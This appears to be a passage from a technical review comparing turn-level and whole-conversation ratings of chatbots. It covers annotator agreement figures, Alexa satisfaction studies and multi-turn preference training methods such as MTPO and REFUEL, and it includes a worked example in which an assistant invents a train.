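|---|---|---|
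| Dialogue ratings | 18 of 48 | 6 |
| Dialogue comparisons | 6 of 48 | 14 |
| Turn ratings | 26 of 48 | 43 |
| Behaviour labels, all 16 | 53 of 96 | 55 |

Dialogue ratings found the most differences per hour. For overall quality alone, however, turn ratings separated four pairings, while dialogue ratings and comparisons separated one each. A single pass of turn ratings over these conversations would take a little over five hours. The dialogue ratings took six hours, but they also covered the other seven qualities.

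The turn-level methods may look better here than they should. The team compared behaviour labels with a test of proportions, which normally treats every reply as an independent observation. This tends to produce too many significant results, as it did in Schessl's data.

Comparisons did badly partly because they had so few labels. With 32 comparisons and no ties, a bot must win 23, or 72%, to reach significance on a two-sided sign test. In Smith and colleagues' comparisons of human chats, only the difference in reply length produced a win rate above 72% on the preference question. In the Emory study, comparisons found a significant difference between bots in only six of 48 tests, and two or three would be expected by chance at the 5% level if the bots were identical. This result doesn't contradict the Facebook trials, in which comparisons often outperformed ratings, because those trials used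 more labels and chose bots with known differences.

The Emory team concluded that dialogue ratings may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and recommended adding behaviour labels to find out what is wrong with a particular bot. The bots it tested were weak by current standards, contradicting common sense in about 15 to 20% of replies and ignoring the user in about 10%. For an assistant that rarely makes such mistakes, most of these labels would be "no" for nearly every reply, so they would presumably separate systems less well.

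### Who does the rating

The Emory team first tried three groups of readers. Too few students took part, and too few workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a general crowdwork site, passed the training. Only the Surge HQ readers, whom the company had picked for their past performance, finished the trial batch. The agreement figures for behaviour labels therefore come from a selected and trained group.

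In the follow-up, Finch and colleagues added two groups of readers: eight students who had not taken part in the conversations and three chatbot developers. They used only dialogue ratings and dialogue comparisons. The table shows alpha for overall quality, first between two readers from the same group and then between a reader and the student who held the conversation.

| Readers | Ratings, same group | Comparisons, same group | Ratings, reader and participant | Comparisons, reader and participant |
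|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge HQ readers | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Students | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Developers | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The perfect score for developers is based on 11 pairs of conversations, and the negative score for students on 19, so neither is strong evidence. The last two columns are based on more data. None of the groups came close to reproducing the participants' opinions of their own conversations, whether by rating or by comparing.

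Raters can disagree about single conversations and still reach similar conclusions about the bots. Finch and colleagues cite an earlier study of 15 chatbots in Amazon's Alexa Prize contest, which found a correlation of 0.93 between users' average scores and those of Amazon employees. In their own data, they measured how large a difference each group of raters found between each pair of bots. With developers left out, these estimates rarely differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations between groups using ratings, but they differed more between groups using comparisons. The developers found larger differences between bots than the other groups did, and on many qualities their estimates were more than 0.4 standard deviations from those of other groups. Some of the disagreement between groups will be sampling noise, especially for the developers, who rated only 177 of the 400 conversations.

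The researchers recommend ratings because they are more stable across groups, and advise against using developers to find out what ordinary users would think. For more factual qualities, such as consistency, they prefer readers who were not in the conversation. Forty-six students had signed up to talk to the bots, but after repeated attempts the researchers found only eight outside readers willing to rate the conversations.

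### Agreement figures from 2026

Subasic and colleagues collected labels on single replies in a fixed context. Professional writers wrote conversations of about 11 messages on everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. Language models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, then wrote their own version of a message at each point. Five annotators saw the history, the original message and the model's version, and judged whether the two messages matched in content and style and whether the model's version was reasonable. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five gave the same label to about a quarter of the items. Full agreement is hard to reach with five people. If each independently gave the most common answer 76% of the time, all five would agree on it about 25% of the time.

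*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) reports human comparisons of whole conversations about booking hotels and restaurants, in which language models played both the assistant and the customer. Two people read each of 175 pairs and chose the assistant that would satisfy the customer more, or called a tie. They agreed on 47.4% of pairs (kappa 0.189). Without ties, agreement was 65.1% (kappa 0.304). These kappas imply chance agreement of about 35% with three possible answers and 50% with two, so only part of the increase of nearly 18 points reflects better agreement beyond chance. The remaining pairs were also easier to judge, because the excluded ones were those that at least one reader had rated about the same.

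Agreement was 0.33 for replies in one study and 0.189 for whole conversations in another, but the studies differ in too many other ways to conclude that small units produce cleaner labels.

| | Subasic and colleagues | Shoaeinaeini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One reply | Two whole conversations |
| Question | Does it match a reference, and is it reasonable? | Which would satisfy the customer more? |
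| Raters per item | Five | Two |
| Items | Include random replies and close paraphrases | Matched pairs that differ in how the assistant handled the customer's personality |
| Agreement | Kappa 0.33 | Kappa 0.189, or 0.304 without ties |

The random replies and paraphrases were easy to judge, and annotators agreed on them most. The matched pairs were deliberately hard to judge, because both assistants had the same task and the same underlying model. Even so, the two kappas are nearly equal without ties.

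An older paper, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), reports much higher agreement for comparisons of single replies. Crowdworkers' choices matched those of experts in 86% of cases, and the two groups picked opposite winners in 6.5%. These figures are not corrected for chance, and they measure agreement between crowdworkers and experts, not among crowdworkers. A fair comparison of single-reply and whole-conversation judgments would need the same raters to answer the same question about the same conversations, once reply by reply and once as a whole.

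## How turn ratings relate to the rating of the whole conversation

Developers often average turn ratings to score a conversation, which assumes that each turn counts equally toward the overall judgment. Several research teams have collected ratings of both single replies and whole conversations on the same transcripts, so this assumption can be checked.

### Better replies, worse conversations

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, introduced FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog), a set of human ratings of conversations that Google had released with its chatbot Meena. The set covers 40 conversations between a person and Meena, 44 between a person and the chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 between two people, one of whom played the part of the system. Five crowdworkers judged each conversation without knowing which system was in it. They rated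 three of the system's replies one at a time, then read and rated the whole conversation.

The workers answered eight questions about each reply, such as whether it was interesting, relevant, specific or fluent. They answered ten about each conversation, including some that make little sense for a single reply, such as whether the system was diverse and whether it recovered from its errors. Only one question, the overall impression from 1 to 5, appeared at both levels.

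| Who played the system | Overall impression of single replies | Overall impression of whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku | 3.81 | 3.10 |
| Meena | 4.19 | 4.11 |
| A person | 3.85 | 4.60 |

Meena's replies also scored higher than the humans' on all eight narrower qualities, but the humans scored higher on all ten conversation-level qualities. Raters judged Mitsuku almost as good as a person on single replies but 1.5 points worse on whole conversations. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute this to replies that benefit the conversation later on.

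The reversal could also come from the sample of replies. Three replies are a small part of a conversation, and the paper describes them as hand-selected in one place and randomly sampled in another. If they were hand-selected, we can learn little about the other replies from their average. Mehri and Eskenazi also treat the larger gaps at the conversation level as a sign that those ratings are more reliable, but larger gaps show only that the ratings separate the systems more.

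Workers agreed on the overall impression almost equally well for single replies (a correlation of 0.82) and whole conversations (0.83). Both figures are inflated because the researchers removed some labels before measuring agreement. They dropped the label furthest from the average of the five if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest label is always past that threshold unless all five are the same, so the rule removed the most divergent label whenever there was any disagreement. The paper is also unclear about whether it compared each label with the average of the others or with an average that included the label itself. In the latter case, five workers answering at random would show a correlation of about 0.45.

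Mehri and Eskenazi then fitted a regression to see which narrower qualities predicted the overall impression. For single replies, relevance mattered most (18% of the total weight), followed by interest (16%) and fluency (14%). For conversations, a likeable personality mattered most (12%), followed by understanding the user and coherence (11% each). The conversation-level weights are nearly flat, since ten equally important qualities would have 10% each. They were bound to look somewhat flat because the researchers' formula for the percentages gives a positive share even to a quality with no effect.

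### Whose turns and whose verdict

Readers supplied every label in FED, so comparing readers with participants requires conversations that the user also rated. A team at Amazon had some. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) released a public corpus, ConTurE (Conversational Turns Evaluation), and analysed private recordings from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

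ConTurE has 119 written conversations with chatbots from a research competition, with 1,006 rated turns. Crowdworkers had already rated the conversations as wholes. The Amazon team asked three more workers to mark each reply as disliked, somewhat liked or liked, and took the majority answer. Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings was 0.31, about the same as for the Emory readers' ratings of the overall quality of whole conversations (0.29).

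In that study, ConTurE has no ratings from the participants, so only the Alexa recordings allow a comparison of readers with users. Members of the public chatted with a social chatbot and could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when they stopped. For 687 of these conversations, an annotator read the transcript, marked each reply as appropriate or not, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The average of the turn marks correlated at 0.50 with the annotators' ratings but only 0.16 with the users'. Squaring these correlations shows that the turn marks account for about 25% of the variation in the annotators' ratings and under 3% in the users'.

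The first figure is partly an artefact, because the same annotator gave both kinds of label and her general opinion of the bot would affect both. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest several reasons why the second figure is low. The annotators could reread the conversation, while users had only heard it and may have forgotten parts of it. The annotators also worked from text, so they missed the tone of voice. Finally, ratings on a 1-to-5 scale are noisy.

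Noise alone can't explain the correlation of 0.16. A program estimated how positive the user sounded from the words and the audio, and the average of its estimates had a correlation of 0.38 with the user's rating. The users' ratings therefore contained a signal that was mostly absent from the annotators' turn marks.

Participants' ratings of a whole conversation follow their own ratings of its turns. *What Went Wrong?* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2021) gives figures for ConvAI, a 2017 chatbot contest in which people could mark each of their partner's messages as good or bad during the chat and rated the conversation at the end. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

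| Participant's rating of the conversation | Conversations | Turns marked good | Turns marked bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 406 | 1,371 | 23% |
| 2 | 537 | 726 | 1,168 | 38% |
| 3 | 345 | 720 | 623 | 54% |
| 4 | 308 | 1,262 | 320 | 80% |
| 5 | 169 | 783 | 111 | 88% |

The share rises at every step. Marking was optional, and someone who has decided that a bot is hopeless may mark everything bad, so some of the rise will come from one opinion recorded several times. The rise still suggests that turn ratings and conversation ratings were weakly related in the Alexa data more because different people gave them than because one rates a turn and the other a whole conversation.

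Ratings from people who only read the conversations are consistent with this. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, a 2022 study, examined 40 conversations in which a system helps with a task. The relevance of individual replies alone explained 57% of the variation in overall impression, while whether the system understood the user, judged over the whole conversation, explained 63%. The same annotators gave all the ratings.

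Outside annotators may also find it easier to match a user's rating of a single reply than of a whole conversation. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) reports that annotators agreed with users more closely on individual turns than on the whole session. Some of the users who gave much lower ratings than the annotators complained that the agent had been too slow to reply, which a transcript doesn't show.

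### First impressions and last ones

Averaging turn ratings gives each turn the same weight. In a companion paper, *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, however, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) report that later turns in a conversation had more effect on its rating, though they give no figures. Smith and colleagues' regression on BlenderBot chats also suggested that later turns had more effect, which they attributed to recency.

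In primacy, the counterpart of recency, the first items in a series count for more. Both effects appear when people recall a list of words, as they remember the beginning and the end better than the middle. If they do another task before recalling the list, the advantage of the last words largely disappears, but that of the first words remains. First impressions of people also tend to influence how later information about them is judged. A rating collected the day after a chat, instead of straight after it, might therefore depend more on the opening.

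Besides memory, another possible cause is that people often leave a conversation because something has just gone wrong. The last turn is then informative however well they remember the rest. In ConvAI, conversations rated 1 lasted about six turns on average, against 12 or 13 for all the others. This explanation could apply to the Alexa users, who could stop when they liked, but not to the BlenderBot chats, which all had six turns.

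People who look back on an unpleasant experience, such as a painful medical procedure, also tend to judge it by its worst moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. If the same is true of conversations, failures would count for more than successes. These rules can give very different results for the Georgia conversation. The woman's live ratings were 2, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 5, and she gave the whole conversation 3. Her 5 at turn 3 was for the train to Kazbegi, and she would presumably have lowered it to about 2 once she knew that the train did not exist.

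| How the turns combine | Ratings given live | With turn 3 changed to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Weights rising steadily from 1 to 6 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Ratings below 4 count double | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Weighting the later turns more heavily moves the result away from her overall rating of 3, because the conversation ended well. Getting close to 3 requires both using what she later learned about the train and giving failures extra weight. The example is invented, but no rule for combining live turn ratings can include what the user learned after she gave them.

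### Two ways to rate a voice assistant's turns

The unit of judgment can also be the whole conversation so far, even when annotators give a rating after every turn. In Interaction Quality, a 2012 scheme that researchers developed using recordings of a bus-information service, an annotator rates the dialogue up to that point from 1 to 5 after each turn.

Amazon's researchers wanted labels for Alexa and found this scheme a poor fit because Alexa's users jump between unrelated requests. When someone asks for music, interrupts it, and then cancels an appointment, it is hard to say how well "the dialogue so far" is going. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed Response Quality instead. The annotator hears the whole conversation and rates each response by how far it satisfied the request, from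 1 (the system failed to understand the goal) to 5 (it satisfied the goal completely). The annotator doesn't keep a running score but does use the user's next message as evidence, so a rephrased request or a sigh of frustration counts against the response before it.

The team gave two reasons for the change. Annotators have to work hard to keep track of the dialogue so far, and faulty turns are hard to find because each label depends on the turns before it. If the earlier Savannah plan lowers the running score at turn 2, for example, the label there seems to mark down the Tbilisi plan, even though that plan is good.

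To compare the schemes, eight users worked through 30 predefined goals on Alexa. For 15 goals they rated each response, and for the other 15 they rated the interaction so far after each turn. Three annotators per scheme then rated the same turns.

| | Interaction Quality | Response Quality |
|---|---|---|
| What each rating covers | The dialogue up to this turn | This response |
| Turns rated | 700 | 950 |
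| Agreement among annotators (correlation) | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with the users' own ratings | 0.36 | 0.76 |

*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) reports slightly lower figures for Interaction Quality, 0.20 and 0.32. It also reports that the scheme had fewer turns because the researchers left out those where users were unsure what to say about the interaction so far. The scheme's annotators also had to mark where the user began something new, and their agreement on this was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.16).

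Response Quality did clearly better on this material, but voice commands favour it. Most of the Alexa features in the test handled each request separately, and a request to cancel a 7 p.m. appointment either succeeds or fails. The agreement of 0.94 is far higher than in any of the chatbot studies. When three novices rated 400 turns under the same scheme, their agreement was 0.75. Interaction Quality had been reliable on calls about buses, where each caller has one goal, and a conversation about planning one trip is closer to those calls.

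Annotators rating Response Quality see the user's next message, which gives them some hindsight that a live user lacks. An annotator who heard the woman correct the assistant would know that the Savannah plan had failed, and one who read as far as turn 5 would learn about the train. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), 40 annotators instead rated satisfaction at each exchange from the conversation so far, before considering what the user said next, and then rated the whole dialogue. Their ratings of each exchange were therefore based on information closer to what a live user has when judging.

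The wording of a turn scale can also settle a question that should be judged over the whole conversation, such as whether extra turns were worthwhile. In the second paper, a response earns 4 instead of 5 if it satisfies the request but "takes extra turns before meeting the request". An assistant that asked "country or state?" before planning a perfect trip would apparently lose a point.

### Predicting the user's final rating

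Amazon's team also tested how much expert turn ratings help predict the rating a user gives at the end. For the second 2019 paper, ten users pursued 40 goals and rated 1,042 conversations. A model that classified conversations as satisfactory or unsatisfactory was right 68% of the time, and 79% of the time when it also had turn ratings predicted by another model. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 100 conversations, so the gain amounts to roughly 11 conversations.

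Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) later ran a larger study, *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, with 3,129 conversations on two voice systems. They suspected that users don't weigh every turn equally, so they built a neural network that predicted the expert's rating for each turn and learned a weight for each turn. The network used the weighted result and its own summary of the conversation to predict the user's rating. The table shows the correlation between these predictions and the users' actual ratings.

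| Model | Use of turn ratings | First system only | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | None | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Decision trees | Plain average of predicted ratings | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | None | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Neural network | Weighted, learned together with the final rating | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Turn ratings improved each kind of model by 0.03 to 0.07, but the margins of error are about as large as the gains. Without turn ratings, models using the text and timing of the conversation still achieved most of the best model's performance, so the ratings added modestly to performance.

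The learned weights were larger on failed turns, which Bodigutla and colleagues present as support for their suspicion. But in the sample conversation they print, the largest of the 12 turn weights is only about 23% greater than the smallest. The expert's ratings average 2.97 with those weights and 3.08 with equal weights.

In Bodigutla and colleagues' other example, a user tries and fails to book a restaurant table but still rates the conversation 4. The model predicted 2.3, and they call the user generous. The expert's turn ratings average 3.6, which is closer to the user's rating, but partly because two turns in which the system stayed silent after "OK" and "Stop" were rated 4 each. An average of turns gives those the same weight as the failed booking.

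Correlations can't show whether better turns cause better conversations, but one early experiment tried to test this directly. Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, trained a model on crowdworkers' ratings of single replies, then used it to choose among five chatbots' replies at each turn. Readers rated the resulting conversations 3.47 on average, against 3.31 for the best of the five bots alone. The gain is small, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The crowdworkers had also agreed poorly about the turns, with a median correlation of 0.40 between two judges. Choosing replies turn by turn does not appear to have harmed the conversations overall, but the bots were talking to themselves after an opening taken from Twitter, where clarifying questions and other replies that help only later would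 rarely matter.

### From the final rating back to the turns

Users rate whole conversations far more often than anyone labels single turns, so it would be convenient to recover the turns from the totals. *What Went Wrong?*, the paper with the ConvAI counts, tries this. Its model assigns every utterance i in a conversation a rating r and a weight w, and predicts the user's final rating q as their weighted average:

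q = Σ rᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Training compares only q with the user's rating. The model gets no turn labels, but across many conversations it can learn which kinds of utterance go with low ratings. Finch and colleagues trained it on 38,693 conversations from Amazon's Alexa Prize contest and, separately, on the 2,459 from ConvAI.

The researchers then checked how often the model ranked a bad utterance below a good one. It did so about 81% of the time on the Alexa data, where two of the researchers had marked the problem turns, and 73% on ConvAI. Guessing would give 50%, and the two researchers reached 82% to 85% when tested against each other. A cruder method, which trains a model as if every utterance had the same rating as its conversation, got 76% on Alexa and 74% on ConvAI, so the more careful model was slightly worse on ConvAI, the smaller dataset.

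With enough dialogue labels, a model can therefore locate some faults. But the method is limited, as the model often wrongly gave low scores to turns close to the user's request to stop, which result from dissatisfaction as much as they cause it. It also gave low scores to turns near a user's remark that he had no pet or no job. Human judges saw nothing wrong with these turns, but the researchers think the model may have been right, because the bot had little to talk about with such people.

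### Satisfaction with current assistants

Most of these conversations date from before 2021, when bots often failed to make sense. With current assistants, a user's satisfaction depends more on what she wanted and less on whether the reply was coherent. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a language model can reproduce users' own ratings. In the study, 90 users planned recipes, gifts, trips or a course of study in Chinese-language conversations and rated 6,474 replies from 1 to 5.

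Judges that saw only the conversation reached correlations of about 0.2 at best. A judge that also had a summary of how the same user had rated replies on other tasks reached 0.36. Simply copying the user's score for the most similar past reply reached 0.33, so a good part of the improvement came from knowing how strict the user was. The judge was a fairly small model, and a stronger one reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few key turns may dominate a user's final experience, but they did not test this.

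The gap between these figures and the 0.76 for Response Quality is large. The Response Quality judges were trained people, and anyone listening can tell whether Alexa cancelled an appointment. A stranger has much less evidence of whether a gift suggestion disappointed someone. In programming, the next message often helps, because users tend to paste the error or point out the mistake. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to rate each reply in real coding conversations, then checked the ratings by hand, partly by looking for complaints or thanks in the user's next message. The model and the manual check agreed in over 87% of cases, though the check can't show what users thought when they didn't react.

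Averaging turn ratings also hides any trend within the conversation. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, looked for one in a negotiation training exercise where a virtual character speaks to the learner over 23 turns. The study had 38 participants, who at each turn chose between a line by a professional writer and one by a version of Llama 3 trained on similar scenarios, then rated both. Ratings of the human lines rose slightly over the dialogue, while ratings of the model's lines fell. The gap in overall quality, rated out of 5, shifted in the writer's favour by about 0.03 points per turn, or about 0.6 over the whole exercise. Averaged over all turns, the overall quality ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

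The decline is hard to interpret because the experiment used only one scenario and each participant judged only one half of the dialogue. The learner's lines were also scripted to follow the human version of the character, so they weren't written as replies to the model. In a second experiment, with a language model as judge, the gap widened in other scenarios too.

The participants' choices did not show the same trend. They preferred the human line at 20 of the 23 turns, but the model's share of choices ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19, with no significant slope. A developer who collected only comparisons would have seen that the model usually lost, but would have had no clear sign that it was getting worse.

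## What models learn when trained on each unit

Developers collect labels to change how an assistant behaves, so the most direct test of a unit of judgment is to train the same model on each kind of label and compare the results. A few experiments since 2024 come close to this. In most of them, language models both supplied the labels and played the users.

### From one preference to an update for every turn

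Comparing two finished conversations produces one preference, but an assistant that replied ten times has ten replies to learn from. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the algorithm in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, uses these steps to train on every reply from that one preference.

1. The assistant holds two conversations that start from the same opening.
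2. A preference model reads both finished conversations and returns the probability that the first is better. It learned to do this earlier, from a stock of labelled pairs.
3. That probability becomes the result of the first conversation, and one minus it becomes the result of the second.
4. Another network, the value model, reads a conversation up to a given turn and predicts its result. It learns by comparing its predictions with what happened.
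5. Each reply gets an advantage, an estimate of how much better things went after it than the value model had predicted.
6. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original assistant.
7. The updated assistant holds new conversations, now competing against its updated self.

The value model divides the credit among the turns. The table applies the method to the Georgia conversation, using invented predictions and assuming a final result of 0.40. A reply's advantage is the change in the prediction from just before that reply to just before the next one, plus 0.95 times the next reply's advantage. Shani and colleagues used the same factor of 0.95. The example leaves out the penalty for drifting.

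| Reply | Predicted result before the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Savannah plan | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 2. Tbilisi plan | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 3. Train to Kazbegi | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| 4. Packing advice | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| 5. Apology and minibus | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 6. Full itinerary | 0.35 | +0.05 |

The prediction falls most, from 0.42 to 0.30, when the woman says she cannot find a timetable. Because her message comes just after the harmless packing advice, that advice gets a little of the blame. Many other conversations will contain packing advice with no imaginary train before it, so training on a large number of them should shift the blame to the turn that introduced the train.

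In the theoretical version of MTPO, the new probability of a reply y after a history h is proportional to

μ(y|h)^(αη) × π(y|h)^(1−αη) × e^(η × Q(h, y))

Here π is the current policy, μ is the original assistant, η is the step size and α is the strength of the penalty. Q is the chance that a conversation continuing from y beats one the current assistant holds from the beginning, minus any penalty.

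Suppose the assistant asks "country or state?" in 20% of conversations, and those conversations beat its typical conversation 60% of the time. The other 80%, which open with a guess, must win 47.5% of the time, because a policy wins half the time against itself. In the first round, when π and μ are the same, a step size of 2 gives the question a weight of 0.2 × e^1.2, or 0.66, and the guess a weight of 0.8 × e^0.95, or 2.07. The assistant will now ask in 24% of conversations.

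Shani and colleagues prove that repeated updates approach a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time when the penalty is included. The proof covers problems small enough that every probability can be adjusted separately. Their version for language models is simpler and leaves out the term that keeps each update close to the previous policy.

They also built a conversation-level version of ordinary RLHF. It uses the same method, but scores each conversation with a fixed Bradley-Terry reward model instead of using the chance of beating the current assistant.

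### Lessons judged by Gemini

The main experiment, Education Dialogue, uses simulated lessons. Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, wrote conversations in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis to a student who likes to learn in a particular way and may get rude or anxious if taught differently. Two T5 models, small by today's standards (770 million or 3 billion parameters), learned to play the teacher and the student from these conversations.

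Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences, so they came from a language model rather than people. Shani and colleagues say they aimed to match that model's preferences.

Turn-level training used two kinds of label, each comparing two possible teacher replies at the same point in a lesson. For the first kind, Gemini Ultra read the lesson so far and predicted which reply would lead to a better interaction. For the second, the lesson continued to the end from each reply, and the label was based on the finished lessons. This second kind is the forked baseline that did worse than comparisons of whole conversations. Conversation-level training used pairs of complete lessons.

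The table gives win rates with Gemini Ultra as the judge, over 1,000 conversations per comparison. Turn-level RLHF uses the predicted labels, and "no RLHF" means a teacher trained only to imitate the lessons. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO that competes against a blend of the current assistant and the original one.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level RLHF against no RLHF | 79% | 71% |
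| Conversation-level RLHF against no RLHF | 84% | 90% |
| Conversation-level RLHF against turn-level RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against turn-level RLHF | 72% | 93% or 95% |
| MTPO-τ against conversation-level RLHF | 71% | 86% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for one cell, 95.1% for MTPO-τ and 6.9% for its opponent, which add up to more than 100%. Comparing the two forms of RLHF is the fairest test of the unit of judgment, because the other rows with MTPO-τ also change the algorithm. In that comparison, conversation-level labels had a small advantage for the smaller model and a large one for the bigger model.

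A second judge, Flan-T5 XL, evaluated three training runs of each method. Conversation-level RLHF beat turn-level RLHF 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 points across runs. Against the teacher with no RLHF, however, conversation-level RLHF won 79% of the time and turn-level RLHF won 84%. Win rates like these can rank methods differently depending on the opponent.

The two kinds of turn label performed about equally well with RLHF, with the predicted labels slightly ahead (51.5% to 48.5%). Showing the judge a continuation should have helped if the main problem with turn labels were that the judge could not see what came next. Part of the reason it didn't may be that a single continuation is a noisy sample of what could follow. The result also fits Shani and colleagues' suspicions about outdated labels and comparisons confined to one path.

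Shani and colleagues also trained turn-level models with Nash-MD, an earlier algorithm that MTPO extends to whole conversations. Nash-MD did worse than turn-level RLHF, although MTPO did better than conversation-level RLHF. The researchers suspect that the turn-level preference model was inaccurate and that Nash-MD optimized for its judgments more strongly than RLHF did. If so, a stronger algorithm can make poor labels more harmful.

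In the other experiment, Car Dealer, a simulated dealer earns a reward that depends on the sale price, and the preferences came from comparing the rewards of two finished conversations. Ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the reward reached 58.4 on average, and MTPO, which saw only the preferences, reached 57.1. When trained on an existing set of preference data instead, MTPO reached 58.6 and conversation-level RLHF reached 53.2. This suggests that comparisons of finished conversations can carry enough information to replace an explicit score, but the experiment had no turn-level baseline, so it doesn't show whether turn comparisons would have done so too.

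### Histories the model did not write

Developers who use recorded conversations often train the model only on the last reply and treat everything before it as fixed context. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, argue that this causes covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations a model trains on and those it meets in use. Another assistant wrote the earlier replies in the training conversations, but in use the model writes them itself, with its own habits and mistakes.

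In the Georgia conversation, the assistant invents a train at turn 3 and has to retract it at turn 5. If the recorded histories came from an assistant that never invented trains, the model would have had no practice in training at retracting one. A clumsy reply at turn 5 would then make the history at turn 6 even less familiar. Live turn-level labels have the same weakness once training has made the assistant behave differently from the version the raters talked to.

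Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, has the model write its own histories.

1. The researchers draw an opening message, a length of up to five turns, and one of those turns at random.
2. The current model talks to a simulated user until the conversation reaches that length.
3. The conversation goes back to the chosen turn, where the model writes a second reply to the same history. Both speakers then continue to the end again.
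4. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
5. Training changes how likely the model is to give each of the two replies, in proportion to the difference between the scores.
6. The updated model generates a new set of conversations.

For replies y and y′ with final scores r and r′, step 5 adjusts the model so that, as closely as possible,

ln[π_new(y) / π_old(y)] − ln[π_new(y′) / π_old(y′)] = η × (r − r′)

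Each score comes from one sampled continuation of a reply, so the difference between the two scores equals, on average, the difference between the two Q-values. Taking the difference also cancels a term that depends only on the history, so REFUEL needs no value model.

Training on the size of the score difference, rather than on winners alone, can change whether a model learns to ask clarifying questions. In the payoff example, the question was worth 0.85 and the direct answer 0.5, an average difference of 0.35 in favour of the question, but the answer won 52.5% of pairs. With a step size of 2, training on the score difference would move a model that had chosen each reply half the time to asking in about 67% of cases. Training on winners alone would have moved it towards answering directly. Training on score differences works only if the reward model scores finished conversations on a meaningful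 scale.

REFUEL makes new forks after each round, which deals with outdated labels, but it can't teach replies the model never tries. For example, an assistant that never asks "country or state?" gets no evidence about what would happen if it did. Gao and colleagues prove that, if the regression errors are small, the method does about as well as any policy that its own conversations already cover.

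### Training on the last turn or on every turn

Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with baselines that differ in who wrote the conversation history and which replies the model trains on. Every method started from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored the conversations. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts.

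The table gives average win rates over five turns for the baselines that use REBEL, the single-turn method from which REFUEL takes its update rule. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the original model.

| Who wrote the history | Training on the last reply only | Training on replies at any turn, judged by the finished conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
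| The current model | 54.2% | 56.3% (REFUEL, first round) |

Training on every turn and having the model write its own history each added about 3 points to the win rate, and together they added about 5. A second round of REFUEL brought the win rate to 56.6%. These gains are modest, since a win rate based on 500 conversations has a standard error of about 2 points.

The pattern was similar but weaker with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs without a separate reward model during training. With recorded histories, the average was 51.6% for training on the last reply and 52.7% for training on any turn. Training on the last reply with the model's own histories gave 53.7%. Under a third method, RLOO, training on any turn from recorded histories did better (50.2%) than training on the last reply with the model's own histories (48.0%), so the paper's claim that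 the model's own histories consistently beat recorded ones is too strong.

The weakest baseline used recorded histories and recorded replies, as many developers do with existing datasets. It averaged about 46% under all three methods, so it left the model worse than before. The other last-turn baselines instead compared new replies by the model being trained.

Averages also don't show how performance changes within a conversation. The REBEL model trained only on last replies to recorded histories had a win rate of 60.0% at the first turn but 48.4% at the fifth. After its first round, REFUEL rose from 54.6% to 59.4% over the same turns. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B fell from 70.4% to 55.4%, below REFUEL, but still had the higher average, at 61.2%.

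A second experiment used user messages from recorded conversations, so they stayed the same whatever the assistant replied. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, against 80.2% for the best baseline. On UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks, it won 79.6% against 73.4%. Training on more turns evidently does not always help. The baseline that trained on any turn from recorded histories won only 34.4% on UltraInteract, far below the original model, and the discussion of the results does not explain why.

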